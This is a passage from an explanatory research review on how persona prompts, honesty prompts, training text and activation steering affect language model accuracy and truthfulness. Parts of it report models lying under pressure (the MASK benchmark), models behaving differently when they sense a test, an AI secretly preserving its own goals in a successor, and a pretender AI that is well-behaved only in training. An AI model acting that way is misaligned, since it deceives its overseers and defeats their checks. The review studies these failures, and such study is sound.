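| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0% | 78.0% | 46.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.6% | 94.0% | 79.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.7% | 78.7% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96.6% | 96.0% | 92.0% |
| GPT-4o | 97.6% | 97.0% | 79.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0% | 97.7% | 74.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 99.0% | 99.3% | 99.0% |

On average, the strong student scored 0.7 points above the model without a persona, and the weak student scored 13 points below it. A model that already gets 99% can't improve much, so the test can't show much benefit from the strong student persona for such a model. But Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo had plenty of room to improve, and they gained only three and two points, which could easily be chance with 100 questions.

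The weak-student prompt listed the student's difficulties and also told the model to "make realistic mistakes", so part of the drop comes from the model following that instruction. The researchers had first tried a single sentence saying that the student was above or below average, and the two versions produced identical output.

The models often failed to follow even the explicit order. OpenAI's o1 hesitated and made slips like a weak student, but then corrected itself and answered correctly. Asking the models to check whether they had stayed in character cut Claude's score as a weak student from 74% to 27% but made almost no difference to GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Adding the student's race to the description raised Claude's score back up to about 89% for each of the three groups tested. Four of the seven models lost more than twelve points by Senthil Kumar and colleagues' own figures, although they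 write that most lost less than five.

Basil and colleagues tested low-knowledge personas, including "a 4-year-old toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese", on much harder questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, they report that o4-mini scored significantly lower as a layperson, a young child and a toddler, as did GPT-4o as a toddler. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 9.8 points higher as a young child, which they attribute to a quirk of that model. Four of the six models did not do significantly worse as the toddler than as the ordinary assistant.

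Education has a small effect of the same kind. Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared six levels, from "uneducated" to graduate. Each step up added 0.7 points on average, or 3.5 points from bottom to top. The effect varied, and in the largest Llama and Gemma models, accuracy rose with education in most tasks.

### Simulated children know too much

A prompt that lowers a model's score may still leave that score far above the described person's. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) used 750 reading questions that Norwegian pupils aged 8 to 11 had answered. The pupils got 69% right. Six models, told to answer as a typical fifth-grader who "may not always answer correctly", got between 96% and 98%. Prompts written in Norwegian didn't close the gap, and the more capable models tended to be further from the children. Random answers reproduced the spread of the pupils'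 scores better than any model did.

Balog and Bakken then limited what the simulated pupil could know. The model first picked a few statements from the text, which stood in for a child's working memory, and then had to answer from those alone. Its scores moved much closer to the children's. *KnowledgeGain* (2026) reports the same pattern for simulated readers of science news. People answered 35% of its questions correctly, while a model answered 92% without a persona and 90% with a mixture of personas. A memory limit lowered the model's score to 78%, and the option of answering "I don't know" lowered it to 53%.

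With a persona prompt, the model has to infer what a child would know, whereas the memory limit sets this directly. Deleting half the text works regardless of what the model infers about the reader. A program can withhold knowledge in this way to simulate a novice, but no similar method works for simulating an expert, because a program can't reveal knowledge that the model lacks.

Keeping a simulated novice ignorant is harder in conversation. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) studied simulated pupils that teachers practise with. Each pupil had a detailed profile, including mistaken beliefs that it was supposed to keep. In 130 conversations with at least one departure from the profile, the pupils mostly erred by showing too much knowledge, for instance by subtracting correctly when the profile required a mistake. The researchers then took the teachers'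 questions that had led to these departures and put them to five model configurations. GPT-5.3, the model behind the original pupils, repeated this subtraction error in 62% of cases when given the question alone and in 70% to 90% when also given the conversation.

More capable models generally kept to these profiles better, the opposite of what Balog and Bakken found. The prompts may explain the difference. A profile that specifies exactly which mistake to make is an instruction, and better models follow instructions better. With "a typical 10-11 year old", the model has to work out which questions such a child would get wrong, and Balog and Bakken's models apparently didn't do this. More reasoning didn't help Xu and colleagues' pupils either. With GPT-5.5, high reasoning effort slightly increased the failures in conversation.

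### Why less is easier than more

The simplest explanation is that developers train the assistant to be right, so its default character is already about as skilled as any the model can portray, and an expert prompt doesn't improve its answers. A novice prompt can still make them worse, because any model that can find the right answer can also write a wrong one.

Another explanation is that a claim of expertise is weak evidence and an admission of ignorance is strong evidence. Incompetent people often call themselves experts, but competent people seldom say that they know nothing. Suppose skilled authors write 80% of the answers in some body of text and are right 90% of the time, while the others are right 40% of the time. Skilled authors claim to be experts in 5% of their answers, and the others in 4%. Skilled authors profess ignorance in 0.1% of their answers, and the others in 2%. With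 these invented numbers, a perfect predictor would give the following:

| What the author says | Chance that the author is skilled | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about their skill | 80% | 80% |
| "I am an expert" | 83% | 82% |
| "I know nothing about this" | 17% | 48% |

The claim gains two points and the admission loses 32, even though the model can do everything the skilled authors can.

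Alternatively, the assistant may not infer a new author. According to Marks and colleagues, the Assistant is still the one writing, and it uses the persona to work out what the user wants. It would then read "You are an expert" as a request for depth and terminology, and "you are a toddler" as a request for a toddler's manner. The toddler prompt doesn't specify whether the answer should also be wrong, and a user who supplies a PhD-level physics question probably wants a correct answer.

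Testing a base model alongside its instruction-tuned version would help separate these explanations. Both models would need the same questions and several wordings of each prompt.

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| The assistant is already near its best | An expert claim improves the base model but not the assistant |
| A claim is weak evidence | The claim does little even in the base model, but a page of good work on another topic helps |
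| The persona is a request about style | The claim changes the assistant's tone more than its accuracy, and changes it less as a byline on a quoted document than as an instruction |

For open questions, the existing results best support the last explanation, that an assistant treats a persona as a request, because depth, length and tone all changed without a clear gain in accuracy. This also explains why o1 pretended to struggle. For exam questions, the first explanation, that the assistant is already near its limit, seems the most natural, though nobody has measured how much better the tested assistants could have done. The second, that models learn from their training text that self-proclaimed experts are not especially capable, remains almost untested because it is mainly a claim about base models. All three can be true of the same assistant.

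Results from models trained to reason also hint that a persona's identity matters little. Hu and colleagues tested two models that had learned to reason from a stronger model's outputs. Every persona improved their scores in reasoning, coding and science. Experts in the relevant field helped no more than random personas, so the extra text probably prompted more reasoning regardless of whom it described.

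### Bugs and good code in the context

If claims are weak evidence, a sample of the author's work should be stronger evidence. Code is a good test because a program can check the result. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) reported an early case in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced OpenAI's Codex. Codex wrote worse code after a prompt with subtle bugs than after a clean one.

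*Inverse Scaling* (2023) adds that the gap widened as the models grew, although larger models wrote more correct code after either kind of prompt. It attributes the widening gap to imitation. In the training text, buggy code is usually followed by more buggy code, so a better predictor should be more sensitive to bugs. The same model writes better code when the context is clean, so the loss in quality can't come from a lack of ability.

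A much larger drop is harder to interpret. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) gave models the first part of a program to finish. The finished program worked 41% to 55% of the time when the beginning was correct, but only 0.5% to 3% of the time when it contained a potential bug. But a model that wrote the same completion either way would also fail, because the finished program would still contain the bug. The most common completions were often the same in both cases, which suggests that the models hadn't detected the bug, let alone inferred that the programmer was careless.

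The best recent evidence comes from coding agents, which explore and edit a codebase on their own. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same task in two versions of a project that differed only in how secure the existing code was. In real C and C++ projects, the agents wrote secure code 35 percentage points less often on average when similar code nearby was insecure. The agents included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the problem hasn't disappeared with stronger models. In a second experiment, with 96 web applications, insecure neighbouring applications lowered the share of correct and secure programs by only 3.4% compared with no neighbours.

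Agents wrote more secure applications when the neighbouring applications were secure than when there were none. Most expert personas, by contrast, have not improved results compared with using no persona. Telling the agents to be careful about security reduced the effect of insecure neighbouring applications but didn't remove it.

The agents usually had the ability to avoid the vulnerability, since they found it in their own insecure code 70% of the time when Sun and colleagues asked them to review it. When asked instead why they had written the code that way, they said in 77% of cases that they had followed similar code elsewhere in the project.

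This looks more like copying a pattern than inferring what kind of author wrote the code. A programmer who leaves one kind of vulnerability in their code is probably careless about others, so a model that had inferred such an author should write less secure code in general. Sun and colleagues tested something close to this by surrounding the task with applications whose vulnerabilities couldn't occur in it, and the effect on security was small. The secure examples are ambiguous in the same way, since they show both a safe technique and a careful author. Secure code that the agent couldn't reuse would better test whether it had inferred skill.

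Good examples don't always help either. *SoK* (2025) took 200 functions with known vulnerabilities and gave models either the vulnerable version or the repaired one. Models given the repaired version reproduced vulnerabilities no less often than models given the vulnerable one. A repair may change only a line or two, so the two versions may have looked nearly the same to the models. The agents in the later study could also search a whole project for examples to follow.

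### What a base model would do with the same prompt

A base model has to infer what kind of document would begin with "You are a world-class expert in physics", whereas an assistant can treat the sentence as a user's request. An experiment on assistants can therefore show whether persona prompts are useful, but it provides little evidence about how a claim of skill affects a predictive model's output.

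*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) compares seven base models with versions trained further as assistants or for reasoning. The models had to continue real conversations in place of one of the people. The paper describes a base model with the latent-author formula, applied to speakers in a conversation.

The larger base models produced text close to the human text. On a measure where 1 means two sets of text are indistinguishable, they scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on three collections of conversations. The assistants scored substantially lower, and their replies were less varied.

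In one task, the model played a traveller with a private list of ten wishes, including outdoor seating. When greeted with "Hi, how are you doing today?", the real person and the base model both said that they were fine. The assistant said so too, but immediately asked for places with outdoor seating. Assistants expressed between 2.8 and 6.6 of their listed wishes per message, compared with 0.9 for people and about 1 for base models. An assistant that uses a description this way could well fill its answer with signs of expertise when told to be an expert.

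The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the base models received only the conversation, laid out naturally, while the assistants also received an instruction to simulate the user. It also measures how human the text is, not whether an expert's answers would be right. Kang and colleagues say that neither kind of model can easily "unknow" things. In their experience, base models make many typical human mistakes, but less often than people do.

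None of the persona studies of exam accuracy by Basil, Hu, Luz de Araujo, Senthil Kumar and their colleagues tested a base model. The main evidence on base models is still the early work on GPT-3, where praising the translator did no better than a clear layout on the larger model. That experiment would be easy to repeat today, but the results would need careful interpretation. Recent base models have probably been trained on thousands of persona prompts followed by an assistant's replies. Such a model might continue "You are a world-class expert in physics" as an assistant would, because that is how the text usually continues in its training data.

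## Asking for an honest author

Someone who wants a correct answer from a predictive model may ask for an honest author as well as a skilled one. They might write "Answer truthfully" in the prompt or describe a scrupulous scientist. Even if the model writes exactly as an honest author would, the answer may be false.

### Three kinds of honest answer

Suppose the question is how long swallowed chewing gum stays in the body. Many people sincerely believe that it stays for seven years, though it normally passes through within days. Suppose also that a certain model has learned a wrong figure of its own, one month. Someone might call any of these answers honest:

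- "Seven years" is what a sincere person who shares the misconception would say.
- "A month" is what the model itself represents as true.
- "A few days" is true.

A model that predicts a sincere author can predict well and still answer "seven years". A model trained to report its own beliefs would answer "a month". To get "a few days", the user needs a model that both knows the fact and states it.

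*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) builds a similar distinction into a test of honesty by comparing a model's statements with its beliefs, and its beliefs with the truth. A model is inaccurate if its belief is false, and it lies if it states something other than its belief to make someone accept the statement as true. The benchmark takes a model's belief to be the answer the model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a falsehood. This definition is practical, but a neutral question also implies an author, so the answer may still be what that author would say.

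### When an honest author has no solution

Honesty and great skill together are rarer than either alone. If one author in 1,000 has the skill the user wants, and half of those are honest, only one in 2,000 has both. The prompt must supply twice as much evidence to reach the same odds. As with any improbable prompt, the other possible authors include cranks, novelists and even a malign AI.

For an unsolved problem, honesty creates a further difficulty. Suppose 10,000 people have worked on one. One of them has a proof and presents it. Another 99 sincerely present a proof that contains a mistake, and 100 present a proof that they know is wrong. The remaining 9,800 have no proof and say so. With these invented numbers, a perfect predictor would give the following:

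| What the prompt establishes about the author | Authors who fit | Chance of a real proof |
|---|---|---|
| Worked on the problem | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Worked on it and is honest | 9,900 | 0.01% |
| Presents a proof | 200 | 0.5% |
| Presents a proof and is honest | 100 | 1% |

If the prompt establishes only that the author is honest, the model should report no solution 99% of the time. Adding that the author presents a proof rules out these admissions of failure, but most of the remaining proofs are sincere mistakes.

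A report that no solution has been found is useful to someone who wants to know the state of the field, but less useful to someone whose model could find the proof, because the model would be predicting an author who hadn't found one.

### Truthful prompts and truthful personas

The "Professor Smith" prompt, which raised GPT-3's share of true answers to 58%, looks like early evidence that asking for a careful author works. The questions came from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which contains 817 questions that some people would answer falsely. For example, when asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis.

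An answer counted as true if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" was a true answer. With the best prompt, 58% of GPT-3's answers were true, but only 21% were both true and informative. The rest of the true answers gave the user no relevant information. For a human participant, 94% of answers were true and 87% were both true and informative.

Lin, Hilton and Evans found that the choice of prompt significantly changed the share of true answers but not the share that were both true and informative. So the professor prompt seems to have improved truthfulness mostly by replacing false answers with evasive ones. This doesn't show that the prompt brought out any knowledge, although a careful person may behave the same way.

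Larger models were generally less truthful on these questions. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that a mirror is a piece of glass, and the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. A better predictor of human text should also be better at predicting human misconceptions. As Ren and colleagues point out, even larger models have since reversed this trend.

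*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes an explanation of how a model could separate truth from falsehood without labels for either. No author is right about everything, but reliable authors may share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. Joshi and colleagues call these shared features a truthful persona. A model that groups such authors together can infer from a question whether one of them is likely to answer it.

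Fine-tuning Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions raised its share of true answers on the other 164 from 39% to 74%, according to an automated judge. Training on false answers lowered it to 10%. The test questions concerned different facts, so the model could hardly have learned the answers from the training examples. The same amount of training on ordinary trivia or search questions didn't help, so practice at answering questions doesn't explain the gain either.

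A shortcut might explain part of this result. Joshi and colleagues note that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, and that "no" is often the right answer. On 83 questions about misconceptions from another source, truthful training raised the share of answers that human judges rated true only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Untruthful training lowered it to 31%, so, as with novice personas, it was easier to make the answers worse than to improve them.

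They also trained small transformers on equations written by simulated agents. Each operator had two possible meanings, and the researchers randomly chose one as the true meaning. In one version of the data, some agents used the true meaning of nearly every operator and others nearly always used the false one. A model trained on this version predicted that a new agent who had been right about three operators would be right about a fourth. When each training agent was right about different operators, the model's predictions did not show this pattern.

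Since the true meaning was picked at random, the model could only have learned which agents agreed with each other. It could not have distinguished a group that was right from one that shared the same errors. A truthful persona therefore leads to true answers only if the group it represents is right.

The same experiment makes it harder to say what a model itself represents as true. Before the model answered, linear classifiers could read both possible answers from its internal state. They recovered the true answer in at least 92% of cases and the false one in at least 79%, compared with under 48% for the answer to an unrelated operation. The model seems to have computed both answers and then selected the one that suited the agent. If large models do the same, a model that gives a false answer may still contain the true one, but finding it there wouldn't show that it is the model's own opinion.

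### Why models guess

An honest biographer who writes "She was born on" usually knows the date. A model that predicts what this biographer would write will also produce a date, even if the date is a guess, as in the game with the prize and the frog.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

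They explain such errors by comparing two tasks: producing a valid response, and recognising whether a given response is valid. For the second task, they call a response valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They test this rule on an equal mixture of valid responses and random errors. If the training data contain no errors, then

error rate when producing responses ≥ 2 × error rate when recognising them − |V|/|E| − δ

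Here |V| is the largest number of valid responses to any question, and |E| is the smallest number of false ones. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is 2/364, since the right date and "I don't know" are both valid. The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration. It is the absolute difference between how often the responses to which the model assigns high probability occur in its own output and how often they occur in real text. Training with log loss tends to make δ small.

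If the training data contain no clue to someone's birthday, the model can only guess whether a given date is right. Its error rate at recognising the right date is then about 50%, so its error rate when it produces dates must be close to 100%. For arbitrary facts like these, the overall error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, because the number of facts seen only once indicates how many the model has never seen. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

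A model that exactly matched error-free training data would make no errors, so the result doesn't mean that perfect prediction causes them. But an exact match would take a prohibitive amount of data, and a real model can learn how often people state a birthday without learning every birthday. Real training text also contains errors, which a perfect predictor would repeat as often as people do.

A model could avoid all these errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would then predict text badly. Further training could teach it to give that answer only when it should. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so guessing always scores at least as well as giving that answer.

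They suggest stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question, awarding one point for a right answer and none for "I don't know", and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong one. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right. The argument about incentives is convincing, though a survey of benchmarks can't show how much of the guessing those incentives cause.

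*Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) reports that models trained for specialised domains can still recognise which questions are beyond them but no longer say so. An honesty prompt or more training might get them to admit it again, but neither would supply the missing fact.

### Models that know better

A fair test of an honesty prompt needs a model that gives false answers even though it has learned the true ones. Otherwise a false answer may be due to a gap in what the model has learned.

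Ren and colleagues wrote 1,500 prompts that put pressure on models to say something false, for instance in a press statement, and compared the responses with the same models' answers to neutral questions. None of the models whose results they show was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 27% and Grok 2 in 63%. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to be less honest.

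Adding an instruction to be "honest and truthful" raised the honesty score by 12.2 percentage points for Llama-2-7B and 8.8 points for Llama-2-13B. Evasive answers count as honest in this score, so some of the gain may again come from the models evading more often. Both models were also old by 2025.

The role assigned by the prompt seems to account for some of the lies. When GPT-4o was then taken out of its role and asked whether it had lied, its answer matched the benchmark's verdict 83.6% of the time.

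A more natural test uses political censorship. Chinese developers train their models to avoid truthful answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) selects 90 questions on which Qwen3-32B did especially badly. There is good evidence that the Qwen3 models had learned the correct answers to such questions. They often answered falsely but sometimes answered correctly, and they could identify their own false answers nearly as well as an uncensored model could, at least when the prompt attributed the answers to another model.

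Three methods worked most reliably:

- The prompt contained 16 unrelated questions that the model had answered correctly.
- The researchers fine-tuned the model on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects.
- The model continued a plain document instead of a chat. In the document, a "censored Chinese AI" evades the question, and an analysis then introduces the reply of an "Unbiased AI".

Fine-tuning had the largest effect on the smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Across ten answers to each question, the share of known facts that its answers stated more often than they contradicted rose from 26% to 73%. The training data did not cover the censored subjects, so the knowledge must already have been in the model. The examples and the plain document also worked on three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but no method removed all the falsehoods.

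A direct instruction to be honest was not among the most reliable methods. The best instruction for the smaller model was "You are a neutral encyclopedia", which names a source instead of asking for honesty.

The plain document comes closest to asking a predictive model for an honest author. It also removes the chat format in which the model learned to censor, and that alone might have helped. Casademunt and colleagues also had the model write the user's next message, which avoids the assistant's role without describing an honest author. This failed, which suggests that describing an honest author mattered, although the method also kept the chat format.

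The evidence from honest examples is weaker. Filling the prompt with ordinary chat exchanges also made the answers notably more honest, so the honest examples may have worked mainly by disrupting the model's tendency to refuse. Training on ordinary chat data also made the model more honest, although training on the same questions with DeepSeek's answers made it less honest. Fine-tuning on honesty still did better than fine-tuning on ordinary chat.

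Results from deliberately dishonest models are similar. The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes a 2025 study in which Anthropic tested 32 such models. Training them to give honest answers to prompts that encouraged deception raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and adding prompts raised it to 65%. More elaborate methods, including honesty vectors and training a separate honest persona, did worse. *Split Personality Training* (2026) defends the separate persona because it is stored in extra parameters that are switched off while the main model answers, so developers can make it as cautious as they like without affecting the main model.

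In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving object that many models trained to lie may not believe the opposite of what they say. A model trained to call the sky green may now represent it as green, or may have learned to say so by reflex. They surveyed seven families of such models and found only limited evidence of the supposed beliefs in most of them. If a model has no contrary belief, its false answer isn't a lie, so a method that leaves the answer unchanged hasn't failed to make the model honest. This objection applies less to the censored models, because they sometimes state the truth unprompted.

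It is also unclear whether honesty is a single trait that one prompt could select. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* examines seven ways a model can fail to seek the truth and finds very little transfer between them. System prompt design was the only method that worked across all seven. The limited transfer is evidence against a general truthful persona, but the success of system prompt design suggests that a well-chosen description can affect several kinds of behaviour at once.

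### What training text says about AI

When a prompt says "You are an AI assistant", the implied author is an AI, and the model has to infer its character from what it has read about AI systems. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether what a model reads about AI matters by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most material about AI removed. For the last two, they added documents about AI systems that behaved well or badly, which made up about 1% of the training text.

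They then asked each model whether it would take a trustworthy or an untrustworthy action in thousands of situations. For example, it could design its successor to follow its developers' goals or to secretly preserve the model's own goals. One set of questions was based on articles and similar sources, and the added documents described situations like those in that set. The other set came from textbooks, and the researchers wrote no documents for it.

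| Training text | Untrustworthy choices, article questions | Untrustworthy choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect and the bad examples a small one, and only the effect of the good examples extended to the textbook questions. A model that chose at random would score 50%, so a score of 51% is not in itself a sign of a malign character. The results from removing text are better evidence that ordinary writing about AI makes untrustworthy choices more likely.

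The effect of the good examples partly persisted after the models were trained as assistants. When the prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on good examples made the untrustworthy choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI was also more trustworthy than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning about bad behaviour early may make that behaviour easier to target in later training.

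These results suggest that the inferred author's character can matter as well as its skill, but they may have a simpler explanation. For each article question, about 2,800 added documents showed an AI facing a similar situation and choosing well, often with reasons. The model may have learned which option is usually chosen in such texts without inferring anything about its own character. Putting the same questions to a human character would help distinguish these explanations, since the model's beliefs about AI shouldn't affect its predictions of what a person would do. The models were also small, the researchers trained only one of each kind, and a choice between two written options is far simpler than a real decision. None of the questions tested whether a model would tell the truth about a fact.

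*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) raises the problem that a model starting its training as an assistant might infer either that the assistant is trustworthy or that it is only pretending to be. If both characters would give the same answers during training, those answers are not evidence for one over the other. By Bayes' rule, the odds between them stay where the earlier training text set them, which would make the descriptions of AI in that text especially important.

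The argument only works if the pretender never slips. If it would give itself away in one answer in 1,000, then 10,000 trustworthy answers would be about 22,000 times as likely to come from the trustworthy character as from the pretender. A pretender that misbehaves only outside training would leave no such evidence. *Alignment midtraining for animals* predicts that, if AI develops gradually, evidence about how current systems behave will come to outweigh older ideas about what the next ones will be like.

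## Changing the model instead of the prompt

A prompt can only give a model evidence about an author. Someone with access to the model's internal state can instead try to change its estimate of the author directly, usually by activation steering, which adds a vector to that state while the model runs. Training changes the model's parameters.

### A vector for chess skill

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small transformers on 16 million Lichess games. Each game was a string of characters listing the moves, and the models learned only to predict the next character. Unlike Allie, they were not given the players' ratings.

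The models learned to estimate players' skill anyway. From the larger model's internal state, a linear classifier could distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. The same method reached 69.3% on an untrained network.

Karvonen then averaged the internal state over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, and used the difference between the averages as a skill vector. The models played 5,000 games in each condition against the chess engine Stockfish at its lowest level, which is rated about 1300. In half the conditions, each game started after 20 random moves. Draws count as half a win in the table.

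| Model and start | Unchanged | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, random start | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, random start | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Random starting moves look like those of a terrible player, so a model that treats them as evidence should go on to play terribly. The classifier put the player in the weaker group in 99.4% of 4,000 games that began this way. But nobody chose those moves, so they weren't evidence about the player. Adding the skill vector counteracted the false inference, and the larger model won 2.6 times as often. Much of its weakness in these games had therefore come from inferring that a weak player had made the moves.

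The vector didn't bring the win rate back to its normal level. Positions after random moves are unlike those in the training games, so the model may play them worse whatever it infers about the players. Some positions may also have been nearly decided already. Karvonen reports the best result from several vector strengths and choices of layer, so the small gains in games from the normal starting position may be slightly inflated.

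### Examples as evidence, steering as a shift in the prior

In chess, the vector competed with misleading moves. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose a general formula for how the two kinds of influence combine. Suppose a model can behave in a certain way *c*, such as answering as a narcissist would, or in some other way *c*′. Bayes' rule gives the log odds of *c* as a sum:

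log [P(*c* | examples) / P(*c*′ | examples)] = log [P(*c*) / P(*c*′)] + log [P(examples | *c*) / P(examples | *c*′)]

Examples in the prompt change the last term. Steering, in their account, changes the prior odds before it. If *m* is the strength of the vector and *N* the number of examples, the log odds are

*a* × *m* + *b* + γ × *N*^(1−α)

Here *b* is the log odds with no examples and no steering, and *a* and γ measure how strongly the model responds to each influence. The exponent lets each new example count for less than the last. For an ideal Bayesian who treated the examples as independent, α would be zero.

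With the invented values *a* = 1, *b* = −6, γ = 1 and α = 1/2, the model reaches even odds at (6 − *m*)² examples. It needs 36 examples without steering, 16 with a vector of strength 2, and 64 with the same vector subtracted. The probability of *c* also changes fairly suddenly with steering strength. At 16 examples, it is 12% without steering, 50% at strength 2 and 88% at strength 4.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five personas, including a psychopath and someone who believes that life has no meaning. The prompts contained up to 128 statements, each with the persona's yes-or-no answer to whether it would say such a thing. The researchers fitted the four constants to the model's average behaviour at some steering strengths, then predicted its behaviour at others. The predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the results, and the predicted number of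 examples at which the model would switch had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual number.

These correlations make the fit look a little more impressive than it is, because the behaviour runs smoothly from almost never to almost always, and a curve with four adjustable constants should follow that well. It is more informative that the two influences add on the log-odds scale. The personas answered "yes" to half the statements and "no" to the other half, so the vectors can't have worked simply by making one word more likely.

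Describing the vector as changing a "prior" is partly a choice of words, since a fixed shift in the log odds could equally be extra evidence. Either way, the shift is finite, so enough contrary examples in the prompt can outweigh it. Setting the author, in the causal sense, would by contrast give that author a weight of 100% whatever the prompt contained. A stronger vector would take more contrary examples to outweigh, but the formula held only over a limited range of strengths, and very strong vectors push the internal state outside what the model normally uses. Steering had no clear effect on one small model, phi-4-mini.

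### Vectors for personas and honesty

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the main differences between the characters a model can play. They had three instruction-tuned models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, and averaged each model's internal states for each role. The direction along which the roles differed most was nearly the same in all three models. Roles like reviewer and consultant were at one end, along with the model's ordinary Assistant character, and roles like ghost and bard were at the other. When the researchers ran the same answers through the base version of one model, Gemma 2 27B, they found nearly identical directions, so the model had probably learned these distinctions before it was trained as an assistant.

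When told to be a lawyer or a researcher, the unsteered models usually took on the role while still calling themselves AI models. This fits the idea that an assistant treats a persona prompt as a request. Steering them away from the Assistant end made them more likely to claim to be the character, and stronger steering often produced a mystical, theatrical style. The test used questions like "Who are you?", so the steered lawyer may have been no better at law. None of the three main directions clearly measures skill either, so steering a model away from its Assistant character doesn't necessarily move it towards an expert one.

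Honesty vectors have clearer benefits. Ren and colleagues trained small additions to models' parameters that shifted the models' internal states in the direction separating honest from dishonest versions of the same prompt. The models then lied less often on their MASK benchmark, but still lied sometimes. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) used three steering methods, which raised Llama-3.3-70B's honesty score on the same benchmark from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. The gains were largest where the model already knew the relevant fact or the prompt supplied it.

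That is a larger improvement than the 9 to 12 points that two older Llama models gained from an instruction to be honest, though the comparison is rough because the models differ. Some of the gain may again come from evasion. In Anthropic's tests, steering with honesty vectors also did worse than training on honest answers.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that a steering vector almost never puts a model in exactly the same internal state as a prompt could. There are only finitely many prompts of a given maximum length, and each produces one internal state. These states are isolated points in a continuous space, so shifting one of them by a vector has essentially no chance of landing on another. Even if someone chooses the vector so that it does, the two states diverge at the next token.

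The theorem is about exact matches, and different internal states can still produce the same text. In the experiments with personas, 30 more examples could have the same effect on the answers as a vector. But the theorem is a good reason not to assume that users could get a steered model's behaviour by prompting. Mishra and colleagues mention Anthropic's finding that Claude 4.5 gave almost no unsafe responses in standard tests, but gave more when a vector suppressed its awareness of being tested.

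### Better author, same ability

Steering towards a skilled author changes the weights in the latent-author formula, but not what the model predicts for each author. If the model's version of the best author is right 60% of the time, no choice of weights can raise the average accuracy above 60%.

Karvonen's results for games from the normal starting position show how low this ceiling can be. Adding a vector that pointed towards strong players, probably those rated above 2050, raised the model's win rate against an opponent rated 1300 from 69.6% to 72.3%. That corresponds to a gain of only about 20 rating points, from about 1445 to about 1465. Karvonen suggests that the average player in the training games, rated 1690, was already better than the model could play. If so, the model was already inferring a good enough author but couldn't play as well as that author. Subtracting the vector had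 a huge effect because the model was already able to play badly.

The skill vector is a list of 512 numbers for each layer it changes, and it is the same at every move, so it can't contain the right move in a particular position. It also adds no layers, so the steered model does the same amount of calculation per move as before. Search helped Allie much more because it added calculation.

Language models can get around the limit on computation by writing out their working, because each token they write gives them another pass through the network. A vector or prompt that makes the implied author work through a problem slowly can therefore improve the answer a great deal. The improvement comes from the extra writing, which is important for mathematics.

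### Behaviour that no prompt can elicit

If changing the weights on authors isn't enough, the remaining option is to change the model's parameters. Genewein and colleagues give a small example in which this works and no prompt does. They trained networks on sequences of coin flips, using a new coin for each sequence, with every bias equally likely. They then wanted the networks to predict sequences that each came from one of two equally likely coins, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 80%.

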